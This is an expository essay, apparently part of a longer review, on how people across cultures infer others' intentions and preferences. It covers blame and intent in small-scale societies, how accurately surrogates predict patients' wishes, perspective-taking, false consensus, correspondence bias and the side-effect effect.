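People who see the same action may explain it differently. In 1984, Joan Miller published a study in which Americans and Hindus in India explained the actions of people they knew. American adults referred more to the person's character, and Hindu adults more to the circumstances. Young children in the two countries differed much less, which suggests that people learn these habits of explanation as they grow up.

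Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng found a similar difference in 1994 using cartoons of fish. When one fish moved in relation to a group, American participants tended to look for a cause within the fish, while Chinese participants gave more weight to outside causes, such as the other fish. The two groups did not differ in this way when explaining the movements of physical objects. In newspaper reports of murders, reporters for an American paper also wrote more about the killer's character, while those for a Chinese-language paper wrote more about his situation.

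The groups in these studies differ in which part of an explanation they think worth mentioning, but this does not show that one group attributes goals less often than the other. "He ran because the bus was leaving" mentions only the situation, but it explains his running only if he wanted to catch the bus. Someone who says he ran because he was impatient assumes the same goal. The comparison alone also cannot show whether Americans give character too much weight, since the Indian and Chinese participants might be giving it too little.

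### Minds that people avoid discussing

In some Pacific societies, people say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind. In 2008, Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey collected anthropologists' reports of these claims, known as opacity doctrines. Curtin, Barrett and colleagues write in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* that many of these societies also consider it unacceptable to speculate in public about what others are thinking, and may punish people who gossip about others' intentions.

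Scholars have interpreted these doctrines in several ways. People may find it hard to infer what others think. They may infer it as readily as anyone else but keep it to themselves. Or people who grow up with the rule against discussing minds may develop a habit of paying less attention to them, even in private.

Reports from the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea are evidence against the idea that people in some cultures cannot infer what others think or feel. When a Bosavi child mentions what someone is feeling, adults correct the child by stating something visible, such as that the person is crying. The children must be inferring feelings to make such remarks, and the adults must recognise this to object. Alessandro Duranti, who has written at length about opacity (the idea that other people's minds cannot be known) in Samoa, also describes several situations in which Samoans consider intentions.

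It is harder to tell whether people who don't discuss others' thoughts are keeping quiet or have stopped paying attention to them. McNamara, Willard and colleagues, in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, tried to find out on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people regard a person's thoughts as their own business. They asked 72 islanders to judge stories about wrongdoing. Before each story, the islanders listed either thoughts or actions that God or the local ancestor spirits would want or not want, and said whether these could bring rewards or punishments. When someone in a story tried to do something wrong but failed, islanders who had just listed thoughts rated the attempt 0.76 points worse on a five-point scale than those who had listed actions, and nearly a point more deserving of punishment.

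Curtin and colleagues take this as evidence that the islanders were not merely reticent. They argue that if the islanders had been considering intentions all along and deliberately leaving them out of their answers, a reminder to think about thoughts would probably have made no difference. But the islanders had just been discussing which thoughts God punishes, which might make anyone, even someone reticent, readier to say that a bad thought deserves punishment. The experiment therefore shows that islanders can readily use information about intentions, but not whether they usually ignore it or keep quiet about it.

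In another study that Curtin and colleagues describe, indigenous Fijians were less likely than North Americans or Fijians of Indian descent to predict what a person would do from his mistaken belief. They also reported thinking about other people's minds less often. This supports the idea that a rule against talking about minds can weaken the habit of thinking about them, although people who follow such a rule might also be reluctant to admit how often they do so. The habit cannot have disappeared completely, since McNamara and colleagues report that some islanders attribute illness and death to sorcery, which means suspecting a neighbour of wishing them harm.

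### How much intent matters to blame

The largest differences between cultures concern blame. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) read short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. In each story, someone hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or ate a forbidden food. Some versions described the act as deliberate and some as an accident. Others left the intention unstated but gave the person either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

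When an offender had a bad intention or a motive, the odds of a judgement one point harsher were about five times as high. The effect was much larger for theft (a factor of 20) than for food taboos (a factor of 1.5, which could be due to chance). It also varied between societies, and the researchers' estimates imply that the factor would lie between three and eight in about two-thirds of societies like these. By this measure, how much intent mattered depended about as much on a person's society as on the kind of offence.

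The effects were largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. In Yasawa and among the Himba, who herd livestock in Namibia, the researchers found no reliable overall effect. Curtin and colleagues later combined the ratings into a single scale of severity and calculated the gap, in standard deviations, between acts with and without a bad intention or motive. The gap was 1.80 in Storozhnitsa, 1.35 in Los Angeles and 0.08 in Yasawa.

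Participants in every society, including Yasawa, judged a man much less harshly for hitting someone if he was defending himself or needed to get past the other person to reach a bucket and put out a fire. But participants in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa were much more lenient than those in Yasawa toward a man who hit someone because he mistook a playful scuffle for a real fight. In Yasawa, his mistake did not excuse him at all. The islanders may have excused people whose reasons were visible to everyone, such as an attacker or a fire, but not a man whose reason was a mistaken belief. An infant taking the teleological stance can similarly make sense of a detour by seeing the wall.

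Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society consider reasons for action in some judgements, but that how much they do so, and for which offences, varies between societies. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. The study averaged 32 people per society, so a comparison between high and low intent for a single offence rests on about 16 judgements of each. A society in which intent seemed to make no difference may have had too few participants to show one. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, a 2016 post on the Cognition and Culture website, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber criticised how the study combined experiments with ethnography and saw serious weaknesses in its theory and methods.

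### Accidents and failed attempts in Fiji

McNamara and colleagues returned to Yasawa with a larger sample and a more precise test. They compared accidental harm with failed attempts to cause harm, to see whether intention or outcome matters more. They asked 151 Yasawans, 219 Fijians of Indian descent and 561 North Americans to rate such stories, again on a five-point scale. The table shows how participants rated failed and successful wrongdoing compared with accidents.

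| Group | Failed attempt | Successful deliberate wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.20 points less bad than an accident | 0.29 points worse |
| Indo-Fijians | 0.85 points worse | 1.36 points worse |
| North Americans | 0.50 points worse | 0.66 points worse |

The Yasawans were the only group to judge accidents more harshly than failed attempts, though the difference was small and only just reliable. They still judged deliberate wrongdoing worse than an accident, so intent did matter to them. Indo-Fijians, like the Yasawans, put more emphasis on family and community than most Westerners do, but they have no rule against discussing minds. They did not judge accidents more harshly than failed attempts, so a communal way of life alone probably doesn't explain why the Yasawans did.

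The gap between judgments of deliberate and accidental wrongdoing was about twice as large among Indo-Fijians as among North Americans, which complicates the idea that Western societies care more about intent than anyone else. Part of that gap may come from how Indo-Fijians understood the stories. They rated the outcome of the accidents as slightly positive for the victim, and so had less reason to condemn the accidents.

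McNamara and colleagues told participants which acts were accidents, so that everyone would start from the same facts. But when asked whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident, Yasawans rated the accidents near the middle of the scale, more than a point closer to "on purpose" than the other two groups did. The researchers suggest that Yasawans may doubt that anyone does harm entirely by accident. If so, some of their harshness comes from a different view of what the person was trying to do, and intent matters more to them than the study suggests.

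A bad outcome can also change what people think someone intended. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, describe research in which observers judged the same reckless act more harshly when it did severe harm, partly because they concluded the person had been more careless. They also report that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by what the person wanted and believed, but give more weight to the outcome when assigning blame or punishment. Two societies could therefore seem to disagree about intent if researchers asked one about wrongness and the other about punishment.

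### Kinship and strict liability

Curtin and colleagues propose that giving less weight to intent helps families live together in societies where kinship governs most of life. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. His own clan is sure it was an accident, and the victim's clan is sure it was murder. Neither can observe what he intended, and everyone nearby belongs to one side or the other. If compensation depends only on the death, the clans can settle the matter without agreeing on his intent.

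To test the link with kinship, the researchers asked an anthropologist who knew each of the ten societies about cousin marriage, clans, shared land and other signs of strong kinship. They then reanalysed the ratings from 2016. Where kinship was one standard deviation stronger, the gap in severity between high-intent and low-intent acts was 0.30 standard deviations smaller. The relationship was strongest for theft (0.53) and weakest for food taboos (0.11, which could be due to chance).

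This is a new analysis of old data, so it cannot confirm the original findings. With only ten societies in the sample, many other differences between them could produce the same pattern. The researchers allowed for some societies being harsher than others overall, but assumed that only kinship and chance make societies differ in how much intent matters. This probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea had some of the strongest kinship in the sample, yet intent still shifted their judgements by 0.85 standard deviations.

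The researchers also searched anthropological records of 146 societies for strict liability, a rule that makes people answer for the harm they cause whatever they intended. The records had enough information on only 38 societies. Strict liability was clearly present in 16, partly present or uncertain in 10, and absent in 12. Most of the clear cases concerned killings, so they do not show how people in these societies would judge the theft of a bag. Societies with stronger kinship were somewhat more likely to have the rule, but the estimate was so imprecise that there may be no relationship, or the opposite one.

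People can apply strict liability while believing that they can tell what others intend. A driver in Los Angeles gets a speeding fine even if everyone accepts that she misread the sign, because the court doesn't need to settle what she intended.

### How much agreement remains?

Offering people a choice of answers makes their agreement look greater than it is, because some of them guess correctly. If participants in the arrowhead experiment either recognised the action or guessed at random, a score of 80 per cent with two options means that they recognised it about 60 per cent of the time. The Shuar score implies about 58 per cent. The two groups are still close, but both were unsure more often than their original scores suggest.

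Translation can make people from different cultures appear to disagree when they don't. Word choice seems to have mattered even within one language in Berlin, where children aged three to five chose the right answer for only 40 per cent of the chases. The researchers suspect that many did not know the word *verfolgen* ("to pursue"), since some asked what it meant. Researchers who used an unfamiliar word in only one of two cultures could easily mistake its effect for a difference in how people see movement.

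Simple animations leave out most of what makes goals hard to infer. People can recognise a chase from its pattern of movement, but a woman's walk past one café to another looks the same whether she prefers the second or does not know that the first is open. The studies of the Shuar and the Kreung suggest that people in different cultures agree about broad kinds of action and emotion, but they do not test how far people agree about preferences, beliefs and mistakes.

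Asking people to explain the woman's walk in their own words would avoid suggesting answers to them, but it could understate how much they agree. A Yasawan who declines to say what she wants may have reached the same conclusion as a Berliner who says it at once.

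## How accurately do people predict what others want?

The researchers who filmed chases in Berlin could check observers' answers against the instructions they had given the players. Researchers who study preferences have no such instructions, so they usually have to ask people what they want. An observer predicts how another person (the target) will answer a question, the target answers it separately, and the researchers count the matches.

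The number of correct predictions means little without a baseline, which is the score an observer could get without knowing the person at all. If 70 per cent of patients want a treatment, a predictor who always says yes will be right 70 per cent of the time. A daughter who also scores 70 per cent may know very well what her father wants, but her score is not evidence of that.

### What relatives know about patients

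When patients can't make their own decisions, doctors often ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined emergencies and surrogates predicted their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

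Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates' predictions with those of a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. It uses no information about any individual patient. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates, who had often known the patient for decades, were right 78.4 per cent of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than average, since the surrogates also beat their usual 68 per cent. Many scenarios gave no exact odds of recovery, so the researchers had to decide whether each description sounded hopeful.

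Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in a study also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients who had come to a Michigan emergency department for reasons other than a stroke. They asked each patient, and separately the surrogate the patient had named, what to do if the patient had a stroke. The third column of the table, calculated from their data, gives the score for always choosing the patients' most common answer.

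| Choice | Surrogates who matched the patient | Always giving the most common answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| The drug or a standard trial of a new treatment | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| The drug or a trial that favours whichever treatment is doing better | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

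The surrogates were less accurate every time than if they had always given the patients' most common answer. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because someone who had not seen the patients' answers might not know which was most common, especially in the last row.

Kappa measures how far two people's agreement exceeds what we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

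In the first row, patients and surrogates each chose the drug 97.5 per cent of the time, so randomly matched pairs would agree about 95.1 per cent of the time. The surrogates' 96 per cent is barely higher, which gives a kappa of 0.18. Bryant and colleagues object that kappa is misleadingly low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and they prefer a statistic that rates agreement in the first three rows as fairly good to excellent. Their objection is reasonable, since the surrogates would rarely have made the wrong decision about the drug. But testing whether surrogates know the individual patient requires looking at patients who wanted something unusual. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused the drug, but five patients are too few to show much either way.

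More recently, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed answers from 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over whose partners took the same survey. If they became incapacitated and doctors thought recovery unlikely, 94.6 per cent would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment, so predicting this answer for everyone would be right 94.6 per cent of the time. Only 81.3 per cent correctly predicted their partner's answer. About a tenth said they had no idea, but even among those who made a prediction, only about 91 per cent were right.

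The same people predicted how important their partner would rate 11 other things, such as not dying alone, on a four-point scale. They got 5.1 exactly right on average, compared with 2.75 for random guessing. When asked about choosing where to die, 42 per cent were wrong even about whether their partner considered it important or unimportant. Yet more than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who said they knew these wishes very well did predict better, getting 0.66 more answers right than those who said they did not know them.

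Discussing a patient's wishes beforehand surprisingly made no difference in the 2006 review. Some studies did find a benefit. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29 per cent more accurate. Some surrogates may not be trying to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates, mostly educated white American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Such a surrogate might ask for a treatment she knows her father would have refused.

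### Partners, friends and strangers

The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to study what people infer about each other during a real conversation. He films two people talking, then has one of them watch the recording, stop it wherever she remembers having a particular thought or feeling, and write it down. The other person watches the same recording and guesses what she was thinking or feeling at each of those points. Judges rate how closely the guesses match what she wrote, which Ickes calls empathic accuracy. Friends tend to score higher than strangers, though they still miss a good deal. The scores also need a baseline, because a guess such as "she was wondering what to say next" would fit moments in almost any conversation.

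In one of the 25 experiments that Eyal, Steffel and Epley report in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), people predicted how either their romantic partner or a stranger would rate 21 statements on a seven-point scale, including one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. They had known their partners for about 11 years on average, and had met the strangers only in a short introduction. Among those who could use any strategy they liked, people predicting a partner's ratings got an average of 4.6 exactly right and people predicting a stranger's got 3.4, compared with 3 for random guessing. The two groups thought they had got 13.4 and 8.3 right, respectively.

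An exact match on a seven-point scale is a strict test. Correlations take near misses into account, and by that measure the partners' advantage looks larger (0.33 against 0.07). But high correlations need a baseline too. When people predicted how much their partner would like 37 activities, their predictions correlated with the partner's answers at between 0.64 and 0.68. Most people would probably rather visit their family than do the dishes, so anyone could achieve some correlation without having met the partner. Strangers reached 0.40 when they predicted each other's taste in films, probably because the researchers had chosen films aimed at either men or women, which made the other person's sex a useful clue.

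### Asking works better than imagining

People often advise one another to imagine being in the other person's position. When Eyal and colleagues described some of their experiments to 336 people, about two-thirds expected this to improve accuracy. It did not consistently improve accuracy in any of the tasks, which included reading faces, spotting lies and predicting a partner's tastes. In the first 15 experiments, people who tried to adopt the other person's view took longer and did slightly worse on average.

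The final experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking for their partner's opinion on half or all of the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they got right | Correlation with the partner's answers |
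|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 | 0.50 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 | 0.39 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 | 0.65 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 | 0.66 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 | 0.81 |

With only about 20 couples in each group, the small drop after imagining is uncertain, but the benefit of asking is much clearer. The predictors who asked had just heard the answers in words, but they still had to turn them into numbers, and they got fewer than half exactly right.

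Predictors who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The researchers had chosen statements whose answers were unrelated, so learning one answer was little help in predicting the others. This may help explain why conversations about treatment often do so little to improve surrogates' predictions. For example, if a father tells his daughter that he values his independence, she still can't tell from that whether he would want a ventilator after a stroke.

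Imagining another person's perspective does help with one kind of mistake, which is assuming that others share our knowledge. In four of the experiments, participants read about a girl whose sister had moved her violin while she was out, and judged where the girl would look for it. Those who tried to take the girl's perspective were less likely to expect her to look in the new place, which only they and the sister knew about. They had the information they needed and only had to set aside what they knew about the move. But a husband who tries to imagine his wife's taste in films doesn't have the information he needs if she has never told him.

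### Using oneself as evidence

Without other information, people often use their own preferences to predict someone else's, which psychologists call projection. *The "False Consensus Effect"*, by Ross, Greene and House, reports four studies in which people who made a choice tended to think it was more common than people who chose differently did. FORRT's *False Consensus Effect*, a teaching text, describes a 1985 analysis of 115 tests, which found a moderate effect. In an example from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, 30 per cent of a group of students believed that aliens with technology exist, and they thought about 60 per cent of their peers agreed.

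The believers were wrong, but their estimate may have been reasonable. Suppose a student knows nothing about her peers' views and considers every possible share of believers, from none to all, equally likely. Her best estimate is 50 per cent before she counts her own view as a sample of one. Bayes' rule then raises it to 67 per cent if she believes in aliens, or lowers it to 33 per cent if she doesn't. Both estimates follow correctly from what the student knows, so the gap between them is not evidence of bias.

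Most students know something about their peers. If each of these two had also heard the views of ten others, five on each side, their estimates should be 54 and 46 per cent. A believer who still said 60 would be mistakenly giving her own view more weight than anyone else's. SPSP reports that neither teaching people about false consensus nor rewarding them for accuracy seems to remove the effect. This could mean that the bias is hard to correct, but people would also have little reason to abandon the inference if it were sensible.

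Projection can be especially useful between people who are alike. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, questioned the usual view that people rely too heavily on their own attitudes when predicting other people's. Eyal and colleagues cite his finding that married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had given their own.

Suppose a couple agree on 15 of 20 yes-or-no questions. If the husband predicts his wife's answers by giving his own every time, he gets 15 right. If he instead predicts that she differs from him on six questions, but is right about only two of them, he gains two correct answers and loses four, which leaves him with 13. Predicting differences raises his score only if he is right about more than half of them.

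Projecting one's own preferences onto another person produces errors when the two differ a lot, as political opponents may. Meier and colleagues note that surrogates often project their own wishes onto patients. A healthy daughter may want every possible treatment for herself, and so choose it for a father who does not want it. Telling her to project less may not help. In one of the experiments on couples' opinions, imagining the partner's view lowered the correlation between people's own answers and their predictions from 0.57 to 0.37, but the correlation between their predictions and the partner's real answers hardly changed (0.48 and 0.46).

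### What if the target is wrong?

All these scores measure accuracy against the target's own answer. That is reasonable for many purposes because, as Eyal and colleagues point out, what people say about their conscious beliefs and attitudes is still the best predictor of what they will do. But people can be wrong about themselves, particularly when they explain why they did something.

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, as an onlooker would. They found that onlookers who only heard about a situation often gave the same explanations as the people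 who had been in it.

In later experiments on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many people did not notice the switch and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people know most of their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, with the same capacity they use to interpret others. If he is right, an observer's guess may sometimes match a target's own report because both interpreted the target's behaviour in the same way. For example, a woman who always eats at the far café out of habit could tell a colleague that she likes the food better there. If the colleague had guessed the same, a researcher would score him as accurate, although both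 had merely given the most plausible reason for walking past a nearer café.

This concern is much more serious for people's reasons than for their preferences. The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a pair of stockings, but they may still have been right that they preferred it. Most surrogate studies ask what patients want, not why, so Nisbett and Wilson's findings undermine them less. Choice blindness is more troubling because it suggests that people can accept as their own the opposite of what they chose a moment earlier.

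### Other ways to check a prediction

People don't always give the same answer when researchers ask them again about their preferences for future medical treatment, and this limits how well anyone could predict their answers. Estimates of how often the two answers match run from 60 to 80 per cent. Suppose every patient has a settled preference for or against a treatment, but each answer has some chance e of misstating it. Two answers from the same patient will match with probability (1 − e)² + e². If they match 80 per cent of the time, e is about 0.11, and if they match 60 per cent of the time, e is about 0.28. Even a surrogate who knew every patient's settled preference would therefore predict only about 89 per cent of answers correctly in the first case and 72 per cent in the second.

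The surrogates' 68 per cent accuracy looks less bad by that standard. But this calculation assumes that patients' answers vary because they misstate a fixed preference. If patients change their minds, a surrogate could in principle predict every answer on the day the patient gave it. Some patients may also have no settled preference for a surrogate to know.

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans and had it answer a social survey as each of them would. The model reproduced participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The researchers did not ask participants' friends or relatives to make the same predictions, so the study does not show whether the model was more accurate than people close to the participants would have been.

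A person's later choices are another possible standard. A friend who predicts that a woman will take a job in Paris can wait and see whether she goes. This avoids relying on what she says about herself, but it again requires inferring wants from behaviour, and she may want the job and still turn it down. For the patients in these studies, this check is usually impossible. Shalowitz and colleagues note that nobody can find out what patients want once they are incapacitated, so researchers ask them about imagined emergencies while they are well. A surrogate who matches those answers perfectly could still be wrong about what her father would want if he could speak during a real emergency.

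## Which mistakes about motives do people share?

When people misjudge what someone wants, their mistakes may scatter or lean the same way. Suppose a hundred people estimate a student's attitude towards a foreign government on a scale from 10 to 70. If their mistakes are independent and typically about 12 points, their average will usually fall within 2 points of the truth. Because their estimates differ, they can also tell that some of them are wrong. But if all hundred also lean 10 points too high, their average will be about 10 points too high, and asking more people will not help. If that shared error were their only one, they would all give the same wrong estimate, and comparing estimates would not reveal the error.

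In two preregistered replications with 46 and 817 people, Chandrashekar found high agreement about which acts are intentional. But people can all agree and still be wrong, so researchers need a standard other than agreement to identify shared mistakes. They have a good standard for some of the best-known biases, but little more than their own view of the right answer for others.

### Taking an assigned essay at face value

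Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly from another student's exam. Some learnt that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that the exam question had set it. All of them then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). A second experiment, with 97 students, presented the essay as the opening of a college debate.

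| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Experiment 1, side assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Experiment 2, writer chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Experiment 2, side assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

If an assigned essay reveals nothing about its writer's views, the difference in the assigned rows should be zero, but in both experiments it was about half as large as when the writer had a free choice. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to infer that a person's attitudes or character match his behaviour even when his situation explains it. Participants seem to have broken the rule, as the psychologist Gilbert puts it, that nobody should infer a disposition from an act if a strong enough outside force was pushing the person towards it.

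Participants knew the writer's position had been assigned. In the second experiment, those who read a pro-Castro essay written on assignment rated the writer's freedom at 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. In a third experiment, participants heard recorded speeches for or against racial segregation by a speaker who had been given a list of ready-made arguments. The side he took still strongly affected what they thought he believed.

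*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) tried to replicate 28 psychological findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples, most of them outside the United States. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists correspondence bias among the successes. However, the replication left out a condition in which the essay was a poor guide to the writer's attitude, which would have been the most useful one for deciding whether the inference is a mistake.

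People also differ in how strongly they show the bias, which the averages obscure. When Jones and Harris's participants read an assigned pro-Castro essay, some relied heavily on its content and others discounted it almost completely, so their estimates of the writer's attitude varied far more than in any other condition.

### How much should an assigned essay count?

The writers in these experiments were fictional, so they had no true attitudes to misjudge. Calling the inference a mistake assumes that an assigned essay is no evidence of what its writer thinks. Jones and Harris themselves doubted this. A debater who hated Castro could have refused the assignment or left the team, and someone who believes pro-Castro arguments may find it easier to make them fluently.

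Suppose that 20 per cent of students support Castro. When assigned a side, 95 per cent of those who agree with it write a convincing essay, but only 60 per cent of those who disagree do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer supports Castro is 28 per cent after a convincing assigned pro-Castro essay and 14 per cent after a convincing assigned anti-Castro one. An observer is therefore right to think the pro-Castro writer somewhat more likely to support Castro.

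The difference should be small, though. If students with a free choice argue for their own side 95 per cent of the time, the two probabilities become 83 and 1 per cent. Assignment should then shrink the difference from about 81 points to 15, but the difference in participants' estimates shrank only by half. A halving would be correct only if nearly three in four students refused or failed to argue against their own views, and participants who thought the writer had hardly any choice can't have believed that. The comparison is rough because an attitude scale is not a probability scale, but it suggests that people's inferences were probably partly sensible and partly excessive.

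Random assignment gives a firmer standard for identifying mistaken judgements when everyone can see that it took place. *Correspondence Bias*, a review of the field, describes related designs, including a 1977 quiz study in which chance decided which students would invent hard questions from their own knowledge and which would answer them. Onlookers judged the questioners more knowledgeable, although random assignment had made the two groups equally knowledgeable on average. The onlookers were clearly mistaken, but about the students' knowledge rather than their motives.

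### Explaining oneself and others

In 1971, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. Nisbett and colleagues found support for this two years later when they asked male students why they had chosen their girlfriends and degree subjects, and why their best friends had chosen theirs. The students said more about the girlfriend or the subject when explaining their own choices, and more about the friend's character when explaining his choices.

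Textbooks treated this difference as well established until 2006, when Bertram Malle pooled the published studies. After he corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average difference was zero. Psychologists had cited a few supportive studies for decades and ignored many that found no difference or the opposite one. People did blame circumstances for their own bad outcomes and character for other people's, but the pattern reversed for good outcomes, so the two cancelled out in the average.

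Even a reliable difference would not show who was mistaken. A man who says he shouted because he had not slept may be making excuses, or he may be right about a cause the onlooker does not know about.

### Seeing accidents as intended

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people judge every action to be intentional by default and need extra thought to see it as an accident. She gave participants sentences such as "She broke the vase" and asked whether people generally do this on purpose or by accident. If the theory is right, people in a hurry should say "on purpose" more often. According to Eisenkoeck's (2019) doctoral thesis, which tests the theory, Rosset's participants called typically accidental acts intentional 22 per cent of the time when they had 2.4 seconds to answer, and 15 per cent when they had 5 seconds.

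Eisenkoeck repeated the experiment online with 294 people and found a similar gap, 32 per cent against 27. But hurried people also guess more, and guessing moves every percentage towards 50. Her hurried participants made more mistakes about both plainly accidental acts (12 per cent against 5) and plainly deliberate ones (9 per cent against 4). Guessing on 10 to 15 per cent of answers would roughly account for those mistakes, and would also produce about half of the gap on the vase-like sentences. When Eisenkoeck excluded people who got more than one plain sentence wrong, a gap of 5 points remained, so guessing may not explain all of it.

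Other evidence is mixed. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (*Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones*, 2012) found that time pressure did not make people more likely to judge ambiguous acts intentional. Participants also responded faster to unintentional acts, although the theory predicts slower responses. Wording may also matter. Strickland, Fisher and colleagues (*Syntax and intentionality*, 2014) found that time pressure made people more likely to attribute intention to a sentence's grammatical subject, but less likely to attribute it to the object. Monroe, Reeder and James (*Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, 2015) found that people judged simple, concrete behaviours to be intentional whatever they had learnt about the person's state of mind. They argue that judgements about more abstract actions work differently.

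Nobody has counted how often people break vases on purpose, so we cannot tell from Rosset's percentages whether her participants were wrong. James Moore and a colleague avoided this problem, as Eisenkoeck describes, by filming a movement they knew was unintentional. A hidden pulley pulled down a key with a person's finger strapped to it. Participants were told that either the person or the pulley might be moving the key, then watched what was really the same movement 24 times. They wrongly judged it intentional 64 per cent of the time. This was a reasonable guess, since people usually press keys on purpose and the film gave no clue either way. In later experiments, people had to remember strings of digits while they watched. This should have made it harder for them to override a default assumption that movements are intentional, but it did not reliably make them judge the movement intentional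 more often.

Some people are much more likely than others to see harm as deliberate. In 1980, Kenneth Dodge had boys work on a puzzle and then learn that another boy had knocked it apart, with clues that suggested hostility, suggested an accident, or left the intent unclear. When the intent was unclear, aggressive boys reacted as if the damage had been deliberate, and other boys as if it had been an accident. Psychologists call the aggressive boys' tendency hostile attribution bias. Later reviews found the same association between aggression and this bias across many studies, though it was usually modest and its strength varied a lot.

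The bias towards suspecting hostile intent makes people disagree, so only people who have it can share the mistake. It is also hard to call the suspicion a mistake when researchers deliberately made the event ambiguous. Aggressive boys are often unpopular, and other children may harm them on purpose more often. If so, their suspicion would come partly from experience.

### Harm as a side effect

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he does not care about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In Knobe's study, 82 per cent of people said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. When the story said "help" instead of "harm", only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally.

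This side-effect effect is one of the largest in the field. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* gives its size as 1.75 standard deviations in *Many Labs 2*, compared with 1.45 in the original study, and lists a second successful replication. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (2026) tested 2,295 people in Germany and found a wider gap between the harm and help cases than most earlier studies had, with 90.5 per cent calling the harm intentional and 92.5 per cent declining to call the help intentional.

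*Examining the replicability of the knobe effect* (Rasouli Manesh) did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students. Each student read one of 16 stories. That left only 26 readers per story, which should still be enough to detect a gap as wide as Knobe's. The effect may therefore depend more on the story, the translation or the readers than the other replications suggest.

People who show the effect may not be making a mistake. Both stories state what the chairman knew and wanted, so readers have nothing to get wrong about his motive. Readers differ only in when they apply the word "intentionally", which some researchers think should not depend on whether the result was good or bad. Some philosophers reply that people call the harm intentional only because denying it would seem to excuse the chairman. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* found no sign that anger drives the judgement, but does not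 rule out that a wish to blame him explains part of it.

People may also be drawing a sensible conclusion about his attitude. We expect most people to mind harming the environment, so a man who goes ahead anyway reveals much more about himself than one who accepts a harmless bonus. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) found that judgements of intention followed the attitude that participants took as the default. Changing that default changed the judgements as predicted.

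### Overestimating self-interest

In 1998, Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported that students expected a payment to make their peers much more willing to give blood, but it made far less difference to whether the students said they would give blood themselves. A year later, Chip Heath reported that business students overestimated how much a bank's customer-service staff cared about pay and other external rewards, compared with the staff's own rankings of job features.

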